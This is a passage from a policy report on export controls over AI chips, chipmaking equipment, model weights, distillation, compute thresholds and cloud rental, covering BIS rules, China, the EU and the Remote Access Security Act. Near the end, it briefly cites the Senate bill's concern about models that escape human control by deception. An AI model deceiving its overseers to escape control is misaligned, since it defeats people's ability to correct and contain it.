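At first the rule also disrupted foreign companies. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, told its American employees in October 2022 to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later BIS excluded from the rule people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in a list of allied and partner countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The exclusion makes sense because an American at ASML already has to follow Dutch export law. It doesn't cover employees of a company whose majority owner is headquartered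 in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule now mainly affects American companies and Americans who work for Chinese employers.

### Controlling the ability to produce

Governments control chipmaking equipment because of what its owner can make with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this reason in December 2024, when it described production inside China as another way for the country to obtain advanced chips. It had said in the Federal Register's *Export controls on semiconductor manufacturing items* (2023) that AI built on such chips could improve military planning, logistics and electronic warfare.

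A standard silicon wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. A plant that processed 10,000 wafers a month, with half of the chips working, would make roughly 3.6 million chips a year, about four times the number of AI chips that BIS approved for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Chips from Chinese plants would be slower because the plants have older machines, and the chips would also need high-bandwidth memory. But unlike a license for a batch of chips, which allows one delivery, a machine can go on producing for decades.

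The controls cover equipment for steps such as printing circuits on silicon, depositing thin films and etching them away. They also apply to many machines made abroad. Under the December 2024 rule, a foreign machine can be subject to the EAR because it contains a single chip from a factory that uses American technology, as nearly all modern machines do. BIS exempted exports from a list of countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls.

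The policy has worked well for the most advanced machines. Only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that chipmakers use to print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has withheld permission to ship them to China since 2019. The policy has worked less well for older lithography machines, because a plant can use the same machine to make car chips or, with extra steps, much more advanced ones. In 2023 TechInsights found that a Huawei phone contained a chip that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made on a 7-nanometer process without EUV. Chinese companies also bought about $50 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than companies in any other country. They bought much of it legally, for older processes.

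A buyer of equipment still depends on the seller for spare parts, software and engineers after the sale. A complete EUV machine fills about 40 freight containers and needs constant maintenance. A government can stop this support years later, so it has some power over a plant that already has its machines.

### What the rules leave out

The largest exclusion is for published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting unclassified technology or software on an open website generally takes it outside the EAR. A researcher may also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author or journal editor if the aim is to publish it.

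Much of the knowledge behind modern AI falls under this exclusion. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. PyTorch, which many developers use to train models, is open-source. Open model weights are outside the controls too, and even the Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule did not cover them. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. Meta's license prohibited military use by contract, but export law had not stopped the researchers from downloading the model.

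BIS could narrow the exclusion, as it has done before. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, as do certain files that let a machine tool produce a gun. Making a similar exception for published AI research would be legally risky, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. It would also hurt American researchers, who learn from one another's papers and increasingly from Chinese ones.

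Hiring experienced engineers is the other main way around the rules. Liang Mong-song, a senior engineer at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, left in 2009 and went on to work for Samsung. TSMC sued, and Taiwanese courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC. China had not obtained any of ASML's EUV machines, but in December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

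Export law only partly covers these cases. General skill and experience are not "technology" in the legal sense, while a specific unpublished recipe may be. Prosecutors often rely on trade-secret law instead. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers.

### Training on another model's answers

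Developers can also learn from a strong model through distillation, which means collecting its answers to their questions and using them to train another model, usually a smaller one. Many AI companies distill their own models, but the dispute is about Chinese developers who distill American ones.

The export rules barely address know-how transferred through online access to a language model. In 2014 BIS advised that a customer who uses software online without downloading it has not received an export of software, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance* (2026) explains. The law firm stresses that the advice depended on its specific facts, and BIS gave it years before anyone sold access to a large language model. The same reasoning still seems to apply, because the customer receives text while the weights stay with the provider. That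 text would raise an export question only if it contained controlled technology, such as an unpublished process recipe, and a correct solution to a programming problem does not.

American companies have relied on their terms of use instead. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. In February 2026, according to Defense One (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month.

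The government took up the complaint in April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, whose author favors sanctions, describes a memo in which the White House promised to share information with American companies and to consider ways to hold the foreign developers accountable. A House committee also advanced a bill that would require the government to identify the companies responsible, publish a list of them, and consider adding them to the Entity List.

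In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies Anthropic had named of breaching American companies' terms of use. The agencies called distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the claims had no factual or legal basis. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the ministry also argued that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese companies.

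Officials from the two countries had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026). The Americans warned that some of the conduct could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese said they were open to acting in such cases but made no firm commitment. It isn't clear how strong an intellectual-property claim would be. In 2025 a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, so the models' answers may not be protected.

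Sources also disagree about how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

Distillation probably can't replace ordinary training. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. But developers need far less data for the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason through problems and follow instructions. AsiaOne describes an academic project in which researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for further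 training of one of Alibaba's models. Good answers are probably much more useful at that stage than their volume suggests. The government hasn't published the evidence needed to support the official claim that such answers are the core of Chinese strategy.

So far the companies' own defenses seem to have had more effect than the official response. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. In a mid-October blog post, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) reported that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons. Its case suggests that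 listing is a limited remedy, because it makes it harder for a company to buy American chips but doesn't make a model's answers a controlled item.

### How China and the European Union do it

China's rules address the transfer of technology more directly. Its 2001 regulations on technology import and export define an export as moving technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. They mention patent licenses, technical services and the transfer of technical secrets. The government also publishes a catalogue of sensitive technologies. Companies may not export some of these at all, and need a license to export the others.

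In August 2020 the government added technology for "personalized information push services based on data analysis" to the second group. This covers recommendation algorithms such as TikTok's. The government made the change about three weeks after President Trump issued an order against TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. It gave Beijing a say in any sale, because ByteDance must get preliminary approval before it begins serious negotiations with a foreign buyer, and a license after it signs the contract. When the two governments worked out a deal for TikTok's American business in 2025, Chinese officials said it would include a license to use the algorithm.

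The catalogue describes techniques, and it sets no threshold of speed or size for recommendation algorithms. A small company's recommendation system can therefore need a license, just as ByteDance's can. But ordinary use of TikTok is not a transfer, because a user in Ohio receives videos and not the algorithm. Neither the catalogue nor the regulations contain a rule on renting out computing power.

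The EU's main export control law is its 2021 dual-use regulation. It defines an export to include sending listed software or technology out of the EU electronically, describing it over the phone, and making it available online to somebody outside the EU. So an engineer in Munich exports a controlled design by putting it in a shared folder that a colleague in Shanghai can open.

The regulation has separate rules for technical assistance, which includes training, advice and passing on working skills. The assistance can take place entirely inside the EU if the recipient is visiting from elsewhere. But a provider needs authorization only if the assistance relates to a listed item and the authorities have warned that the item may be for certain weapons or military uses. A provider who knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorization. The American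 rule on US persons, by contrast, applies specifically to advanced chip plants, whether or not the person involved knows of a military purpose.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending know-how abroad | An export if the technology is within the EAR; a license depends mainly on the list and the destination | An export; listed technologies are off limits or need a license | An export if the technology is on the EU list |
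| Sharing it with a foreigner at home | A deemed export | The 2020 Export Control Law covers supplying controlled items to foreigners | Covered as technical assistance to visitors, for certain weapons and military uses |
| Cloud computing | Suitably encrypted storage is not an export | No rule on renting out computing power | The preamble favors easier licensing for transmissions to a cloud; no rule on renting out computing power |

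In the EU and the United States, these cloud provisions cover where a company keeps its technology and who can open the files. They were a response to engineers storing designs on foreign servers, and they don't address a customer who rents chips to train a model.

### Are the AI controls about technology transfer?

The rules largely control the transfer of chipmaking know-how. The entries on design software and process know-how, the limits on US persons and the controls on equipment are all meant to keep China from learning to make advanced chips or getting the means to make them.

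For AI itself, "technology transfer" is mostly the wrong description. A company that buys an H200 learns very little about how to make one. It gets the ability to do a lot of arithmetic, which the controls on 3A090 chips are meant to deny it. The foreign direct product rule adds to the confusion because it bases US legal authority over a chip made in Taiwan on the American technology used to make it. That know-how went to the Taiwanese factory, with permission, and the Chinese buyer never receives it.

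Governments control hardware as a substitute for controlling the know-how for building AI models, which is hard to contain. Copying a file takes seconds and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. An engineer who understands a training method can use it for a whole career without further help from its inventor, and a government can't take that knowledge back. Chips are easier to track because a few companies make the best ones and developers need thousands of them.

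Chipmaking know-how is somewhat easier to protect than know-how for training models, since much of it comes from years of practice with particular machines. A new plant can't learn from a stolen manual why half of its chips fail, which is partly why experienced engineers are so valuable to SMIC. Training models also takes experience, but developers publish more of what they know, and they can test an idea in days if they have the chips. Better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given result, so each one that spreads makes the hardware limits a little less effective.

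## Does any rule count computing done rather than hardware held?

No American export rule in force in December 2026 counts cumulative compute, but BIS published one that did, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Most of the rest of the rule limited how many AI chips other countries could accumulate.

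### A license for weights

BIS created a new entry, ECCN 4E091, for model weights. It wanted to control weights because a thief can copy them instantly, keep the model permanently, and more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with threats such as biological weapons. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if they became available.

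BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because smaller models were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier.

Exporters needed a license for every destination. A license exception covered companies headquartered in the United States and 18 other places, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, if they stored the weights securely. BIS would presume denial for companies headquartered anywhere else. Customers could still use the models online, because BIS put no new limits on access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

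### How BIS counted operations

BIS explained the count with a simple network of N weights. Running one piece of data through the network takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes another 4N. For D pieces of data, this gives:

training operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens. A model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so N is 37 billion. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

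The count applied "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". Developers often repeat part of the calculation to save memory, which can increase the work the chips do by a third. BIS probably didn't mean to count this repeated work. If so, a developer could calculate the total from the model's design and the size of its dataset, without measuring anything in the data center. The 10^26 figure was therefore closer to the computing a training run requires than to the computing the chips did.

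Bit length also made no difference under 4E091, which counted a 16-bit operation and a 4-bit operation as one operation each, whereas TPP gives the 16-bit operation four times the weight.

BIS also had a rule for models trained on other models' output. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. Suppose a company trained a small model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished answers from a model with unpublished weights that had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model's total would be over 2.3 × 10^26, so its weights would need a license.

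This provision could have covered heavy distillation, but probably not the kind Washington and Beijing are arguing about. The exchanges Anthropic complained of would probably make up far less than 10 percent of the training for a model like V3. A developer would also need to know how many operations it took to train the closed model, a figure American companies rarely publish.

### Further training, open weights and foreign models

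Any further training of a closed model added to its total number of operations. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would reach the threshold after another 10^25.

BIS treated published weights differently. It left them outside the control, and a company could also build a closed model on top of them without a license if the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the number needed to match the best open model if that was higher. (In its introduction to the rule, BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

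BIS gave several reasons for exempting open models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought their benefits outweighed their risks for now. For example, small research groups use open models to study safety, and small companies have built leading translation tools with them.

The exemption also covered some closed models. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one, so it meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best open model. But it set the limit in training operations. A closed model was exempt if training it had taken fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model.

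Suppose matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations. Closed models would then be exempt up to that number. If instead a developer published an equally good open model that took only 3 × 10^25, the threshold would stay at 10^26. A weaker closed model that took 2 × 10^26 would still need a license, even though anyone could download a better model.

BIS created a new foreign direct product rule for models trained abroad. It treated a data center like a factory, with the chips and servers as "major components" and the weights as the product. If a developer in Paris used H100s to train a model with 10^26 operations, the weights would be subject to the EAR. Fine-tuning them later on uncontrolled chips would not change that. The developer could use the license exception to send the weights to a German company, but would need a license to send them to an Indian one.

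### Did the threshold limit anyone's computing?

For most developers, the rule did not restrict training itself. A company in California could train a model with 10^27 operations, or ten such models, without asking BIS. It needed permission only to export the weights or, in some cases, to share them with a foreign employee. BIS used the threshold to decide which models were important enough to control.

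BIS made an exception for companies it had approved to receive chips without individual licenses, which it called validated end users. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy of the rule in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists their conditions. Without BIS's permission, these companies could not train a 4E091 model outside the United States and the 18 favored places, or train one for a customer headquartered outside them. Buyers who received chips under the license exception for the 18 places had to promise not to rent them out for such training.

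These conditions did limit computing. If a Brazilian company rented chips from an approved data center to train a model, the operator would have had to stop the training run before it reached 10^26 operations. But the limit applied to each model separately. The same customer could have trained ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each, for a total of 9 × 10^26, and could have run finished models without limit.

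### Caps on accumulated chips

The chip part of the rule divided the world into three groups. Companies from the favored places could buy AI chips for use there under a license exception. China, the other D:5 countries and Macau still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Brazil, could buy a limited amount, which BIS measured by adding up the TPP of the chips.

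The table converts the main limits into numbers of H100s, using a TPP of about 15,800 per chip. The last column shows how long that number of H100s would take to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100s | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 59 days |
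| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 73 days |
| The same company, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 9 days |

BIS could double a country's allocation if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips. Once a country reached its limit, BIS would deny further applications.

The country limit covered only some of the chips in a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not count chips that arrived before 2025 or small orders, which needed no license. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that chips belonging to approved companies did not count either. Once approved, a company used its own allocation instead of the country's. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, so a country with three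 of them could have held more than a million H100s by 2027.

Large cloud companies from the favored places could apply for a broader approval, with limits set as shares of their own capacity. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), such a company could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the favored places, with no more than 7 percent in any one country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its capacity in the United States. Because the limits were shares rather than fixed amounts, a company that doubled its capacity at home could double it abroad.

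All of these limits measured installed capacity, or additions to it. A country with 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation would perform about 6 × 10^26 operations a year. At 10 percent it would perform about 1.6 × 10^26, and if the chips sat in a warehouse it would perform none. It would have used up its whole allocation in each case. The limit did cap annual computing, since 50,000 H100s can't perform more than about 1.6 × 10^27 16-bit operations in a year. But the cumulative total grows each year the chips run, and the owner needs no new license to keep them running.

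BIS seems to have been more concerned with how soon other countries could train an advanced model than with how much they computed in total. It set the allocations for approved companies so that their clusters would be about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models. This approach makes sense if training runs last a few months and developers are racing one another, but it does little to stop a developer willing to train for a year.

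The rule required approved companies to report their chips to BIS twice a year, and AGORA lists a separate duty to keep usage logs. BIS could ask to see a company's records, but it didn't require regular reports of how many operations the chips had performed.

### How the rule ended

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The agency said the requirements would have held back American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and American allies had protested against the rule. The objections were mostly about the country tiers and the paperwork rather than the counting of operations.

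The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during that time whether the parts that repeated earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) were still valid. In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of the rule, including 4E091 and the country allocations, and noted that it had never enforced the rule. It kept a license exception that lets companies move AI chips between countries for development, manufacturing and storage. Companies can now export closed weights to most customers without a license, however much compute was used in training, though controls on particular recipients and end uses still apply.

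BIS never enforced the rule, so developers didn't have to classify their models and BIS didn't have to check their calculations. As a result, nobody knows how well a control based on operations would have worked.

### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used the 10^26 figure. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above that number of operations, including how they protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

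The order also required owners of computing clusters to report any cluster in a single data center that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, if its internal network was fast enough. That is the combined 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. The government would therefore have learned about both large clusters and large training runs, and could have compared the two.

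None of this limited what a developer could train or where it could send the result. BIS proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a week after the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

### Why count operations at all?

Developers usually get better models by training larger ones on more data, and both increase the number of operations. BIS described a general consensus that, for a given model design, more training compute goes with better performance. It also noted that developers set a compute budget before they start training, so they know whether they will cross a threshold long before anyone can test what the model can do.

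The count doesn't depend on the chip. Here is how many of each chip a developer would need to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, again at 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed:

| Chip | Number needed |
|---|---|
| H20 | 196,000 |
| A100 | 93,000 |
| H100 | 29,000 |
| B200 | 13,000 |

Under the 2023 chip rule, Nvidia could sell the H20 to China but not the other three chips. A threshold of 10^26 operations would apply equally to all four training runs, and Nvidia couldn't get around it by designing a slower chip. It also wouldn't affect most developers, because the run on H100s would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million at $2 an hour.

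*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommends using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, and other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Sara Hooker was more skeptical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Later developments have mostly strengthened Hooker's argument.

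### What a training total misses

The number of operations needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that it had halved about every eight months since 2012, though the true figure could be from five to 14 months. If that rate continued, a model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2025 would need about 1.4 × 10^25 in December 2026, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover it.

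BIS could have lowered the threshold over time, but the rule would then have covered more and more ordinary models. The chip rules have a similar problem, but BIS at least knows which chips are on sale. Developers of closed models often keep their training methods secret, so BIS would have had to guess how much efficiency had improved.

Lower-precision arithmetic lets a developer perform a given number of operations with less hardware or in less time. A B200 can perform four times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly with 4-bit arithmetic, and got results close to those of 8-bit training. If a developer could do nearly all of its training this way, it could reach 10^26 operations in about a quarter of the time that 16-bit training takes on the same chips. The model might be slightly worse,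 but the number of operations would be the same.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes, can add a lot of ability with little extra computing. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. The company reported that this stage took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 percent of what V3 needed. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 16 percent to over 70 percent. A regulator comparing only the two models' total training computing would have seen almost no difference between them.

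Some developers use far more computing at this stage. In July 2025 xAI said it had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model as for the initial training. Much of that work consists of generating attempted answers, and it isn't clear how much of it BIS would have counted. The rule most likely treated the attempts as data generated by a model, which counted only if generating it accounted for more than a tenth of the training operations.

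A newer model can also use less training compute than the one before it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, because it put more effort into the later stages of training. GPT-5 was clearly better at mathematics and programming. Another difficulty with the threshold is that developers don't always publish how much compute they used, and OpenAI hasn't done so for either model.

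Finally, a training total leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. The model solved 76 percent of them, and 88 percent with 172 times as much computing. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a shift towards this kind of computing could derail regulation based on training thresholds. He added that the shift would make stolen weights less valuable, since a thief would need many chips to get the best results from them. That is a reason for export controls to focus somewhat less on weights and more on chips.

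These problems apply more to a threshold for a single model than to the general idea of counting computing. A developer still has to run chips if it does less initial training and more reinforcement learning, or if it runs thousands of experiments that don't count towards the final model's total. A limit on all the operations a company performed in a year would include this work. Better methods would still let the company do more with each operation, but it couldn't avoid the limit by moving work from one stage to another. BIS has never proposed such a limit, and someone would have to measure the operations, which is much harder than adding up TPP from purchase orders.

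### What the law counts in December 2026

American export limits now depend on the number and speed of chips, whether the limit applies to a single chip, a company's shipments or the capacity a data center provides to certain customers.

AI safety laws still use thresholds based on training operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a general-purpose model has taken more than 10^25 operations to train. The law presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk", so the developer must test it and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025 and also cover open models.

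California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. Developers above the threshold must publish information about a new model before releasing it, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law limits how much computing a developer may do or requires a license to send a model's weights abroad.

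## Is renting a chip over the internet an export?

Until November 2026, the United States did not treat renting a chip over the internet as an export, and in most cases it still does not. BIS took this position in January 2009 in an advisory opinion replying to an inquiry about cloud computing. In an advisory opinion, BIS tells an inquirer how it thinks the regulations apply to the facts they have described. Hardly anyone rented computers to train neural networks at the time.

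### The advisory opinions

The inquirer described companies that let customers store data or run programs on remote machines over the internet but could not see what the customers were running. BIS (2009) answered that selling computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer. Sending the customer a controlled program or an unpublished technical manual would be an export, but providing the computing would not.

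The inquirer also asked who was responsible for the results. Suppose a customer in Brazil uses a server in Virginia to produce a controlled design and then downloads it. BIS reasoned that the customer gets the main benefit, so the provider is normally not the exporter. But the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States, so the customer isn't the exporter either. On this reading, nobody seems to have an exporter's duties when the design leaves the country. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found BIS's treatment of the provider hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of "export".

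Because the service was outside the EAR, BIS also said that providers had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

Two more opinions built on this one. In January 2011 BIS decided that a cloud provider doesn't need deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who can see its customers' controlled data, because the provider isn't the exporter. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) pointed out that the opinions covered only a few situations and left customers with the burden of compliance.

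BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) answered a question about encryption programs that some foreign government agencies could not download without a license. It concluded that the agencies could use the programs on a server in the United States without a license, because the programs never leave the server. BIS added that technology might still be exported in the process.

### Renting a chip that one can't buy

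These opinions became much more important after October 2022. A company in Shanghai that wanted 1,000 H100s delivered needed a license, which BIS would probably refuse. But the company could rent the same number of H100s in a data center in Malaysia or Virginia and train its model there.

Each step was lawful. The data center's owner had bought the chips for itself, which it could generally do without a license if it was not a Chinese company. The Shanghai company used the chips remotely and never received them, so the rule on companies with Chinese parents did not apply. After training, the Shanghai company could download the model's weights because BIS never enforced its control on them.

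When BIS revised the chip rules in October 2023, it asked the public how it should deal with Chinese developers who used cloud services to get around the rules, but it left its 2009 position in place. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that BIS had "not broadly regulated mere remote access".

### What remained forbidden

Selling controlled chips to a company on the Entity List required a license. But the list restricts the supply of items, so it did not generally stop a listed company from renting remote access to them. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the list since 2019, had rented access to Nvidia's A100s. The restriction might apply if a listed company leased the servers and took control of them, because the data center would then arguably have transferred the chips.

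BIS explained in 2009 that cloud providers had to follow the rule restricting US persons' support for weapons work, even when they exported nothing. An American provider therefore needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or with missiles in certain countries. The government later extended the rule to military intelligence. The rule did not cover a Malaysian provider with no American staff, although a company that sold it chips for such work could still break the law.

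The 2009 opinion also included a reminder that the Treasury Department has its own rules. Treasury sanctions cover services directly, so an American company generally can't rent computing power to a customer in Iran or to a company whose assets the Treasury has blocked. The sanctions on China are much narrower, and most Chinese AI developers could lawfully buy American services.

### The May 2025 guidance

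On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and published a policy statement on training AI models. BIS (2025) called the statement an update to its earlier advisory opinions. The agency had concluded that access to AI chips for training could help China and other D:5 countries with weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

Suppose a data center in Singapore agrees to train a model for a Chinese company that works for a military-intelligence agency. A server maker that knows this may need a license to sell chips to the data center. If the data center already has the chips, using them for this training may count as an in-country transfer, which may also need a license. An American engineer who helps with the training may need a license too, wherever the chips came from.

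In all of these cases, a license is required only if someone knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Knowing that the customer is Chinese is not enough, so the requirement would not apply if the same data center trained a shopping assistant for an online retailer in Hangzhou.

However, a provider didn't need to be certain, because awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. BIS warned companies against deliberately avoiding the facts, and published a list of warning signs and suggested checks. That made it risky to rely on the 2009 advice that a provider didn't have to ask about nationality.

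Lawyers read the statement as preparation for enforcement. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* said that it put data centers on notice that their Chinese customers might be training models for these purposes, which could make it easier for BIS to argue that a provider knew. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* predicted that the agency would rely on the "high probability" part of the definition.

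BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". For a data center in Malaysia that needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips, this was probably a more serious threat than a fine.

The guidance still applied to only a small part of the rental market. A general-purpose language model can write advertisements or summarize intercepted messages, and when training begins, its developer may not have decided who will use it. A provider that asks sensible questions and gets ordinary commercial answers doesn't have the knowledge the rule requires. The guidance covered only training, although the underlying rules on weapons and military intelligence can also apply to running a finished model.

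### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress wanted BIS to be able to regulate the rental itself. In September 2024, the House passed a bill to allow this, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler introduced a new version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025, and four senators introduced their own, S. 3519, that December.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the U.S. House passed it, would add "remote access" alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers in the sections of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that cover what the government may control, license and punish.

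The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item, through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location. The item can be anything subject to American jurisdiction, including software or a chip in Malaysia that falls under the foreign direct product rule. The foreign person can be a Canadian hospital or a Chinese AI developer. Even someone in the United States can qualify, such as a French researcher in Boston who uses a server in Virginia.

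Such use counts as remote access only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that it "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Without this condition, the definition would cover nearly every foreigner who uses an American cloud service. Baker McKenzie infers from the condition that BIS might not regulate some cloud services.

The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence makes more sense for providers that fail to check who their customers are than for the customers, who usually know that they are renting a computer. The bill's penalty provisions cover providers as well as users. The bill keeps the existing standard for criminal cases, in which prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully.

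The bill would give BIS the power to write rules on remote access, issue licenses for it and penalize violations. Nobody would need a license until BIS had written those rules. The Commerce Department would have to tell two congressional committees what risk a planned rule addressed, how the rule would address it and what the rule might cost the economy, but would not need their approval. Latham & Watkins notes that BIS could use the power for technologies well beyond AI chips, or limit it to a few items, users or uses.

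U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the Senate version, is considerably narrower.

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Customers | Any foreign person | The governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies based there or with a parent there, and people under those governments' jurisdiction |
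| Type of access | Any network connection | Rented cloud infrastructure |
| Customer's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Risk test | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years |

The most important difference may be between the House's "could pose" and the Senate's "has demonstrated". The House wording would let the Secretary act on a forecast of what a Chinese developer might do with 10,000 chips, while the Senate wording would require evidence that such use had already created a serious risk. The Senate bill's examples include training models that make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, carry out automated cyberattacks or escape human control by deception. It also lists surveillance that undermines human rights.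 The 2024 House bill had a similar list, which included access to quantum computers and hacking tools.

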